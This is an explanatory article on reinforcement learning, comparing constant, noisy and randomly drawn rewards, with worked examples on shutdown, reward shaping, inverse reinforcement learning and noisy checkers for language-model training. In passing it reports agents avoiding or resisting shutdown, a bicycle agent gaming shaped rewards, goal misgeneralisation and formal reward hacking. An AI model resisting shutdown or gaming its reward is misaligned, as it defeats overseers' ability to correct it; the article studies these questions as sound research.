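# Constant reward, noisy reward and randomly drawn reward functions: three conditions and what follows from each

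## Rewards, policies and the three conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns how to act from numerical scores called rewards. An engineer who wants a robot arm to move an object might give it a positive reward for delivering the object, zero for irrelevant motions and a negative reward for breaking it. The arm then learns by trial and error which motions lead to positive rewards. Developers train language models in much the same way. On a mathematics problem, a checking program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

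A reward normally carries information about what somebody wants. Some questions in AI safety concern cases where it carries none, or where nobody knows which goals an agent has. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved theorems about the behaviour that most reward functions make optimal. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on rewards that depended on a coin toss. Both papers use the language of chance, so it is easy to apply a conclusion from one to the other without noticing that their set-ups differ.

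There are at least three distinct conditions. Under a constant reward, every outcome scores the same. Under a noisy reward, the outcomes have a real ranking, but each reward the agent receives includes random error. Under a randomly drawn reward function, the ranking itself is drawn at random once, and the agent then acts on it.

### States, policies and returns

The Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent in its surroundings. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A state therefore has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. A single camera image is often not enough for a robot, because it does not show which way things are moving. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written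 so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of language models in these terms, with the reward arriving only once the answer is complete.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. A policy could also depend on the time or the whole history, but this does not help an agent that can see the true state and discounts future reward. Such an agent does not need to randomise either, because at least one optimal policy is always deterministic.

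A reward function gives each state or outcome a number, but the reward an agent receives at a given moment can differ from that number. Farahmand's textbook draft *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each reward R as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the state x and the action a. The expected reward is the average of that distribution, r(x, a) = E[R | x, a]. Turner and colleagues use a simpler version, in which each state has one fixed number and the action matters only through the states it leads to. This is enough for most of what follows, with an error term added where rewards are noisy.

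An agent that cared only about its next payment would miss larger ones further off, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all payments from now on. Usually the sum is discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% of its value, and a reward ten steps later for about 35%. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when rewards never stop. A reward of r at every step forever gives a return of r/(1 − γ), so 0.5 per step at γ = 0.9 gives a return of 5.

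Returns depend on chance, both in the rewards and in where the agent ends up, so policies are compared by expected return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. There may be many optimal policies, and they all have the same expected return from any given state, since otherwise the ones with lower returns would not be optimal. Farahmand notes that when several actions tie for the highest expected reward, the agent "can choose any of them". Its choice then depends on a tie-breaking rule outside the reward function, such as a coin flip, the order of actions in a list, or a tendency left over from earlier training.

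### Four outcomes

A small example can distinguish the three conditions. An agent first chooses between "off" and "on". "Off" leads to outcome S, in which the agent stays shut down permanently. "On" leads to a second choice between outcomes A, B and C, and the agent stays permanently in the one it picks. The choices take no time and give no reward. The agent receives a reward when it arrives in an outcome and at every step after that.

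Each outcome lasts for ever, so an outcome worth r per step has a return of r/(1 − γ). The multiplier 1/(1 − γ) is the same for all four outcomes, so their ranking depends only on r. In larger environments the discount factor γ also matters, because an agent may pass through good or bad states on its way to somewhere else, and how much those states count depends on γ.

In the four-outcome example, the reward function can assign any number to outcome S, shutdown, just as it can to any other outcome. Turner and colleagues do the same, modelling shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. Textbooks often represent the end of a task as such a state too, but fix its reward at zero. Under that convention, a reward of 0.5 in every state would mean 0.5 everywhere except after shutdown, where it would be 0, so the reward would rank the outcomes and no longer be constant.

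The numbers are as follows.

| Condition | S | A | B | C | Where chance enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nowhere |
| Noisy reward | 0.8 + error | 0.6 + error | 0.5 + error | 0.2 + error | At every payment |
| Randomly drawn reward function (one possible draw) | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.58 | Once, before the agent starts |

In the noisy condition, each reward the agent receives includes a new random error, and these errors average zero. An agent in outcome A might receive 0.9, then 0.4, then 0.7. The underlying reward stays at 0.6, so S remains the best of the four regardless of the individual rewards.

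In the randomly drawn condition, each of the four numbers is drawn independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then stays fixed. The rewards contain no error, even though someone watching the agent may not know the numbers. A second draw would produce a different row of numbers, very likely with a different ranking.

Drawing independent, equally likely values is only one way to choose a reward function at random. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a philosophical paper on whether most goals give an agent reason to seek power, makes weaker assumptions about the draw. The paper uses utility functions, which score final outcomes instead of giving rewards along the way, but the two are equivalent in the four-outcome example. The draw must be symmetric, so that swapping the numbers between outcomes doesn't change an assignment's probability.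 Every region of possible assignments must have some chance of being drawn. Functions that score all outcomes equally must have probability zero, since a system with such a function has, in effect, no final goals. The four-outcome draw meets all these requirements. It meets the last because the chance that four independent draws from a continuous range are exactly equal is zero. The constant row of the table is therefore a legitimate reward function that the draw will not produce.

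### What is optimal and what a learner ends up with

Each condition raises two questions: which policies are optimal, and which policy a learning process ends up with. The environment and the reward function determine the set of optimal policies, whether or not any agent ever finds one. The policy that a learning process ends up with depends only partly on the reward function.

Q-learning, a classic algorithm, shows why. The learner keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the return it can expect from taking action a in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. It does not know the reward function or the rules of the environment. It sees only its own states, actions and payments, and after each step it adjusts one estimate:

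Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[R + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)]

Here x′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the step size, the fraction of the way the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose all estimates start at zero, α is 0.1, and the learner receives a reward of 0.6. The estimate rises to 0.06. If an error had raised that reward to 0.9, the estimate would have risen to 0.09. The update uses the reward received, and the learner has no direct access to what the reward would have been without the error.

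The learner also has to explore. Commonly, it takes the action with the highest current estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally, so that no option goes untested for long. With enough exploration and a step size that shrinks in the right way, the estimates converge on the correct values. Real training runs stop well before that, so the starting estimates, the exploration rule, the step size and chance can all affect the final policy.

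With language models the gap can be very wide. Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) of the same open OLMo model, both of which scored 3.5% on a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. They trained both with the same method, rewarding correct answers. In their best runs, one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Both had the same task and reward function, and therefore the same set of optimal policies. The difference was in the starting checkpoints, and it did not show in their initial test scores.

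Turner and colleagues' theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, and they acknowledge that in complex settings "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal". They still expect their main conclusions to apply to learned policies, because researchers keep pushing such policies towards optimality. They may be right, but this is an expectation about training that the theorems do not prove.

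### The reward in training and the goal of the trained system

The reward function that developers use in training need not describe what the trained system pursues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a well-known example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

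During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" required the same movements and earned the same reward, so the reward could not distinguish between them. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the training objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma stating that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to this failure. Which goal a system has learned is therefore partly an experimental question. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it experimentally in a deliberately simple world, where agents learn to pursue one object, or first one and then another, and tests in other environments measure which objects they prefer.

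Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, goes further in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reinforcement learning agents do not, in general, optimise reward. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from sampled rewards without learning a model of the environment. Even if one doesn't fully accept the claim, a row of the table can describe either the rewards given during training or the goals of a finished system. These can differ completely. For example, a system might have a definite goal from earlier training while its current training gives everything a reward of 0.5. Tarsney's random draw represents an observer's ignorance of a system's goals. The coin tosses of Mao and colleagues concern training rewards, and the models that receive them may already have all sorts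 of dispositions.

### Three uses of "random"

In this literature the word "random" attaches to policies, to payments and to reward functions.

When "random" describes a policy, chance enters when the agent acts. Farahmand calls a rule that spreads probability over several actions a "stochastic or randomized policy". Calling a policy random does not specify those probabilities. In the four-outcome example, an agent that gives equal odds to every option at each choice ends up in S half the time and in A, B and C a sixth of the time each. To reach all four outcomes equally often, it would have to choose "off" only a quarter of the time. Both policies are random, but the agent shuts down twice as often under the first.

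Chen and colleagues define a random reward as "a feedback signal independent of" both the prompt and the model's answer, equal to 1 or 0 with probability one half each. Unlike the noisy reward in the table, which has a ranking underneath its errors, this reward is pure noise. Every answer has an expected reward of 0.5, so the random reward matches the constant row in expectation, although each individual reward is either 0 or 1.

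Tarsney applies the word "random" to the goals themselves. The paper's "random agent" maximises expected utility and has "a randomly generated utility function". It always picks the option its utility function ranks highest, and chooses at random only when two options tie, so its behaviour is not erratic despite the name.

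## Constant reward: every policy is optimal

Suppose that every state gives the same reward c, including the state after shutdown. Whatever the agent does, it receives c at each step, so its return is

G = c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

The last step follows because everything after the first term is γ times the whole sum, so G = c + γG. The formula doesn't include the agent's actions or the states it passes through, so every possible course of events has the same return. Every policy therefore has the same expected return, however unpredictable the environment is, and all policies are optimal. In the four-outcome example, "off" is as good as "on" followed by A, B or C.

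The argument needs only the expected reward at each step, so all policies also tie under a pure-noise reward such as a coin flip.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that a reward function F makes every policy optimal exactly when adding F to any other reward function leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If every policy has the same return K under F, then adding F raises every policy's return by K, which preserves the ranking. Conversely, all policies tie under a reward of zero everywhere, and adding F to that reward gives F. If adding F never changes a ranking, all policies must therefore also tie under F. Adding a constant reward, such as 0.5 in every state, to another reward function therefore doesn't change which policies are best.

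### What the tie leaves open

Knowing that an agent is optimal normally helps predict what it will do, but not under a constant reward, where every policy is optimal. An agent that shuts down at once is optimal, and so is one that always goes to C, or one that resists every attempt to switch it off. A constant reward therefore gives no grounds for predicting that the agent will do nothing or that it will behave randomly, because these are just two of the many policies that tie.

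An agent with a constant reward has no reason to prefer staying idle to acting, even if acting takes effort. If the effort lowered its reward, the reward would not be constant.

The agent's choice then depends on its tie-breaking rule, which Xu (2025) calls a selection rule in *The Policy Cliff*, a mathematical study of how optimal policies depend on rewards. This rule has no effect when every state has a unique best action, but under a constant reward it determines everything the agent does. An agent may, for example, take the first of the tied options in a list. Such an agent shuts down immediately if the list is "off, on" and runs for ever if it is "on, off". A programmer could switch between these behaviours by reordering the list, without changing the reward.

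The tie also leaves open where a learning process ends up when all its scores are equal, which depends on the training algorithm.

### Bonuses for staying on

A reward of +1 for every step that a system is running is not constant if the reward after shutdown is 0. At γ = 0.9, running forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and choosing "off" is worth 0, so every optimal policy avoids "off". If the reward for running is −1 per step instead, running forever is worth −10, so every optimal policy chooses "off". The policies tie only if the reward per step is the same after shutdown as it is while running.

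Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same reversal in a much more general setting. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, and a related agent that knows its environment from the start. They defined death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, and proved that, for an agent maximising expected reward, this is equivalent to entering a permanent state with reward 0. With non-negative rewards, the agent that knows its environment avoids any action leading to certain immediate death, provided some available action has a value other than zero. With negative rewards, it takes such an action whenever one exists. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour. Subtracting 1 from every reward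 ordinarily makes no difference to behaviour, but here the subtraction applies only while the agent is alive, and the reward after death remains 0.

If a constant reward stops, policies may no longer tie, because the return depends on how long the reward lasts. An agent that receives c per step for T steps has a return of c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is about 6.5 over ten steps and 10 if the reward never stops. All policies still tie if T is fixed in advance. If the agent's actions can change T, it gets a higher return from longer episodes when c is positive and from shorter ones when c is negative.

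Engineers use this deliberately. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) tested their methods in a grid world, which Klassen (2016) describes in lecture slides on the paper. The agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches a goal square, and nothing after that. Every reward it receives is −1, but the optimal policy is still to reach the goal as quickly as possible.

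The timing of a single reward also matters. If a language model receives a score of 1 at the end of every answer, whatever the answer contains, then all answers are worth the same without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a ten-token answer is worth 0.91 and a hundred-token answer 0.37, so shorter answers are worth more even though the score is constant.

### Rewards that vary and still tie

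Rewards can also differ from step to step while every policy remains optimal. The best-known case comes from reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a slow learner. Shaping can go badly wrong. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward on each approach.

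Ng and colleagues avoid this by giving every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adding

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a move from s to s′. An agent that gains by moving to a state of high potential pays when it leaves. Starting from state s₀, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the final term to zero. The total then depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy.

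If the original reward was constant, all policies are therefore still equally good under the shaped reward. The next table shows this for the four-outcome example, with an original reward of zero, γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0 at both choice points.

| Outcome | Potential | Reward on arrival | Reward at each later step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
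| C | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

All four outcomes have a return of zero at the moment of choice, but anyone who looked only at the later steps would conclude that B is the best and A the worst. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against a related misreading, that going round a loop earns no shaping reward at all.

According to that 2026 paper, single steps around a loop can give high reward even though the discounted sum of rewards is the same for every policy.

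A constant reward is a case of shaping. Jenner and colleagues' construction gives every state the potential −c/(1 − γ), so the formula for F yields exactly c at every step. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that, in tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every terminal state, since no later move can cancel what the last one added. For a living bonus of +1 at γ = 0.9, the potential is −10 while the system runs and 0 after shutdown. The move into shutdown must therefore carry a reward of 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10, which equals all the bonuses the agent gives up. The ordinary living bonus omits this reward, so the policies no longer tie.

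Ng and colleagues also proved that if nobody knows how the environment works, shaping of this form is the only addition sure to preserve the optimal policies. Jenner and colleagues show that this remains true with some knowledge of the environment, such as which moves are impossible, provided the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches. When the environment is fully known, other rewards can also make all policies tie. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes changes that raise the reward for one random outcome of an action and lower it for another, leaving the average the same, so no policy gains or loses.

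These results concern optimal policies, but shaping can still affect a learner that is far from optimal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that instead starts with the potential added to its Q-values.

### Terms that break the tie

Training methods often maximise reward plus something else. When the reward is constant, the extra term alone decides which policy is best.

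An entropy bonus is a common addition to the objective. The entropy of a policy's choice is H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the options. It is zero when the agent always picks the same option and highest when all options are equally likely. For a single choice between S, A, B and C, the objective is c + αH, where c is the constant reward and α is a positive weight. Since c is the same for every policy, the best policy has the most entropy and picks each option with a probability of 25%.

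Over several steps, the agent also gains from reaching places where it can be random later. Skalse and colleagues' *Invariance* paper gives the standard formula, in which each option's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes future entropy bonuses. In the four-outcome example, "on" leads to a choice between A, B and C, which adds an entropy bonus of α log 3, while "off" leads to no further choice and adds none. The odds of "on" against "off" are therefore exp(log 3) to exp(0), or 3 to 1. The agent shuts down a quarter of the time, whereas an agent choosing uniformly at each step would shut down half the time.

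If outcome A now contains two buttons that do nothing, and the agent presses one at every step, the future entropy at γ = 0.9 is worth 10 × α log 2. This multiplies the weight of A by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the agent ends up in A about 99.7% of the time and shuts down about 0.1% of the time. The reward is still constant, so this apparent strong aversion to shutdown comes entirely from the bonus for randomness.

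With language models, developers often use a penalty for straying from the reference policy. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, r(y) is the score and β > 0 is the weight of the penalty, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best policy, define

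π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π*. The first part does not depend on π, and the second is smallest when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

If every answer scores c, the factor exp(c/β) multiplies every answer's weight equally and cancels when the weights are divided by Z, leaving π_ref. A model that initially gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time should keep those proportions, whether every answer scores 0 or 100. An entropy bonus would move it to 50–50. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus lead to the same policy only when π_ref is uniform.

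### Almost constant rewards

Real rewards are seldom exactly constant. Let the reward be r = c + εR′, where R′ is some other reward function and ε is a small number. The return of any policy is then c/(1 − γ) plus ε times its return under R′. For any ε above zero, policies rank exactly as they do under R′, so a plain maximiser behaves the same with ε = 0.000001 as with ε = 1.

Suppose the reward is c + εR′, where c = 0.5 and R′ is 0.8 for S, 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. At ε = 0.01 the rewards are 0.508, 0.506, 0.505 and 0.502, so the maximiser always chooses S. At ε = −0.01 the order reverses and it always chooses C. At ε = 0 all four rewards are 0.5, so any choice is optimal.

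A penalty for deviating from the reference policy removes the jump. The table is for a one-off choice between the four outcomes, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

| ε | Plain maximiser | S, with penalty | A, with penalty | B, with penalty | C, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | Always C | 24.93% | 24.98% | 25.01% | 25.08% |
| 0 | Any choice | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.01 | Always S | 25.07% | 25.02% | 24.99% | 24.92% |
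| 1 | Always S | 32.2% | 26.3% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

With the penalty, only the ratio ε/β matters. If β falls to 0.001 while ε stays at 0.01, the ratio is 10 and the probability of S rises to about 84%. So whether a nearly constant reward is harmless depends on the rest of the objective.

Xu proves a general version of this contrast. Optimal values change gradually with the reward. If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal Q-value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). Optimal policies, however, can change abruptly where actions are tied. An entropy bonus makes the policy change gradually again, but also makes it more random.

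Xu applies the result to language models that receive a reward only for a correct final answer. Many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer and earn the same reward, so a small length penalty or bonus for correct formatting can determine which is optimal. This may well explain why models neglect instructions that the reward doesn't cover. However, the theorem is about exact optima, and the behavior of a model whose training stops early won't necessarily change abruptly when its reward changes slightly.

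### Inferring goals from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher observes an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. A reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, whatever the agent does, because every policy is optimal under it, as The Gradient's introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*, points out. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) treated this kind of degeneracy as a key issue.

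The usual remedy is to require that a reward function do more than fit the data. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, choose the reward function under which the expert outscores a poor policy, such as one that acts uniformly at random, by the widest margin. Zero reward does badly on this test because it gives both policies the same score. They note that zero reward can also result when human judges disagree. If one judge prefers the first of two behaviours and another prefers the second, any reward difference between them contradicts one of the judges, and a method that minimises the worst contradiction may give both behaviours the same reward.

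Assumptions about how the agent chooses can also help rule out a zero reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show this for entropy regularisation. If the researcher knows that the agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, then only one policy is optimal under a zero reward, the one with the most entropy over time, so any other behaviour shows that the reward is not zero.

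Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without such an assumption. Because people are not perfect maximisers, the researcher has to infer both a reward function and a "planner" that turns reward functions into behaviour. For any observed policy π, there is an indifferent planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Combined with a reward of zero, this planner fits the behaviour perfectly. The zero reward fits here because the planner ignores rewards, rather than because all policies tie, as in the earlier case.

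Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not exclude this one, even if it seems contrived. Any pair that fits the behaviour yields π once a short program applies the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. The indifferent planner with zero reward can be written as π plus a few lines of code, so it is close to the simplest explanation available. The argument assumes that simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short. It does not make it likely that people have no preferences, but observed behaviour and simplicity alone cannot rule this out. A researcher needs some further assumption about how preferences lead to actions.

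### Constant proxies and reward hacking

Developers often train a system on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the one they care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if there are two policies such that moving from one to the other raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. Otherwise, the two reward functions are unhackable.

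A constant proxy is unhackable with respect to every true reward, because no change of policy raises its return. But in the four-outcome example, an agent can go to C, the worst outcome under the true reward, and still be optimal under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues call a reward function trivial if it ranks all policies under consideration equally, and two reward functions equivalent if they rank those policies identically. Their main theorem is that if two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable, they are equivalent. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable and rewards depend only on the current state and action (averaging over what happens next). The set of policies must also contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and all small adjustments to that policy's probabilities. The set of all stochastic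 policies meets this condition. In the abstract, they state more loosely that two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which leaves out equivalent pairs such as a reward function and its double.

An example shows why small adjustments matter. Suppose the true rewards are again 0.8 for S, 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, and the proxy is the same except that it gives both A and B 0.55. Among the four fixed choices, the proxy never reverses a preference. But switching from always choosing A to choosing S 10% of the time and B otherwise raises the expected proxy reward per step from 0.55 to 0.575 and lowers the expected true reward from 0.6 to 0.53. The pair is therefore hackable once the agent can mix its choices.

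The theorem does not apply to a finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on a finite set, every reward function is unhackable with some non-trivial, non-equivalent reward function, as long as at least two of the policies differ in how often they visit states and take actions. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not have the same effect, because those sets still contain small adjustments in every direction.

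The definition counts any reversal, no matter how slight or how unlikely to come up in training, so a hackable proxy may cause no trouble in practice. The researchers call the definition "arguably too strict".

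## Noisy reward: a real ranking blurred by chance

Let the noisy reward at step t be Rₜ + εₜ, where Rₜ is the true reward and εₜ is an error that averages zero whatever the agent has done and wherever it is. The expected return of any policy is then

E[Σ γᵗ(Rₜ + εₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗRₜ] + Σ γᵗE[εₜ] = E[Σ γᵗRₜ].

The first step uses linearity of expectation, which means the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The second step holds because every E[εₜ] is zero. Each policy keeps the expected return it had without noise, so the same policies remain optimal.

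In the four-outcome example at γ = 0.9, the expected returns are 8 for S, 6 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C, with or without noise. "Off" is optimal whether the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 or 1,000. It is still optimal if the errors stop at shutdown because, unlike a living bonus, they average zero. An agent also couldn't gain by moving elsewhere after a low reward, because the next error averages zero wherever it goes.

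### What noise costs a learner

A learner has to estimate the true rewards from noisy samples. Suppose it averages n samples from S, whose true reward is 0.8, and n from A, whose true reward is 0.6, and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The average for S minus the average for A has mean 0.2 and standard deviation √(2/n). The probability that A has the higher average is therefore Φ(−0.2√(n/2)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

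This chance is about 33% after 10 rewards from each outcome, 8% after 100 and 0.2% after 400. The number of rewards needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to gap. A and B are 0.1 apart, so the learner needs 400 rewards from each, instead of 100, to reduce the risk of misranking them to 8%.

More data helps only if the learner keeps using the old data. With a fixed step size α, each new payment partly overwrites the effect of earlier ones, so the estimate never settles. At α = 0.1, it is only as reliable as a plain average of 19 payments. Such a learner would misrank S and A about 27% of the time, however long it trained. This is why Q-learning needs a shrinking step size to converge.

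### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Noise also causes a bias when a learner takes the maximum of several estimates. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is likely to have been raised by chance errors. *Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Thrun and Schwartz (1993) with explaining this through Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of the maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

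Suppose the learner has seen five rewards from each of the four outcomes. The best outcome after "on" is A, worth 0.6, but the highest of the three estimates for A, B and C averages about 0.85. "Off" leads only to S, whose estimate averages 0.8, its true value. The learner therefore tends to overrate "on" only because it leads to more outcomes. After 100 rewards from each outcome, the highest of the three estimates averages about 0.62, and most of the bias is gone.

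In Q-learning, the term max Q(x′, a′) brings this bias into every update. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how the bias then spreads to preceding states. In the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), the overestimates grew with the number of actions.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates from separate experience. One set selects the action and the other supplies its value. If A wins in one set through lucky errors, those errors do not inflate its value in the other set. The result can be too low, because the first set sometimes selects B or C, but on average it cannot exceed the true maximum of 0.6.

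### Errors that depend on the state, and agents that dislike risk

The invariance result fails if the average error differs between states. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe a sensory error that gives the maximum reward in a state whose true reward is small. If a faulty sensor adds 0.7 on average to the rewards in outcome C, C appears to be worth 0.9 and ranks above S. More data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong ranking. Everitt and colleagues found that standard methods do badly on such problems. They suggest giving the agent richer data than rewards alone, or adding randomness so that it optimises less hard.

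*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) studies a broad class of random perturbations, some of which change the optimal policy. Even errors that average zero can change it if software clips the rewards afterwards. Suppose payments in S have errors with a standard deviation of 2, payments in A have none, and the software clips every payment to between 0 and 1. The average payment in S then drops from 0.8 to about 0.56, below A's average of 0.6.

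The result also assumes that the agent cares only about expected return. Suppose it maximises expected return minus half the variance of the return. If payments in S have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the return at γ = 0.9 is 1/(1 − γ²), or about 5.3. S then scores 8 − 2.6 = 5.4, less than A's noise-free score of 6, so the agent chooses "on". If all four outcomes were equally noisy, each would lose 2.6 and S would still be best.

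### Flipped labels

When a language model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an error has to flip the reward, so it can only lower the reward of a correct answer or raise that of a wrong one, and it cannot average zero in either case. Let ρ₀ be the false-positive rate, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and ρ₁ the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. The average reward is 1 − ρ₁ for a correct answer and ρ₀ for a wrong one. One formula covers both cases:

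E[observed reward] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × true reward.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this relation and its main assumption, that the two error rates do not vary with the question or the answer. The factor 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ is Youden's index, J. If J is positive, better models still get more reward on average. The table compares models that are right 80% and 60% of the time.

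| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Average reward at 80% correct | Average reward at 60% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

With error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the better model still earns more reward on average, but the gap halves from 0.2 to 0.1, and telling the two models apart takes about five times as many answers. With rates of 0.5 and 0.5, the checker is no better than a coin flip. With rates of 0.6 and 0.6, the worse model earns more, so training rewards mistakes. The ranking reverses when ρ₀ + ρ₁ exceeds 1.

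If training also penalises straying from the reference policy, flipped rewards change the optimal policy even when J is positive. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) with clean rewards and by exp(J/β) with flipped ones. For a reference policy that is right half the time and β = 0.5, the best achievable accuracy is 88% with clean rewards and 73% at J = 0.5. Reward errors that average zero would leave that accuracy at 88%.

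If the error rates are known, a correction can remove the bias. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) uses these rates to construct an unbiased substitute reward, and Cai and colleagues use (observed reward − ρ₀)/J. At rates of 0.2 and 0.3, this turns a 1 into 1.6 and a 0 into −0.4. Correct answers then average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. The correction restores the averages, but individual rewards vary more widely, especially when J is small.

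### Random errors in training language models

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.9. A language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.5. Both values are far above the threshold, so training should still work if these errors were random.

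Most of the studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the average removes ρ₀ and leaves J multiplying the difference between correct and wrong answers.

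Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how this affects learning over time. In their simplest model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, only more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J affects the rate of learning but not its fate.

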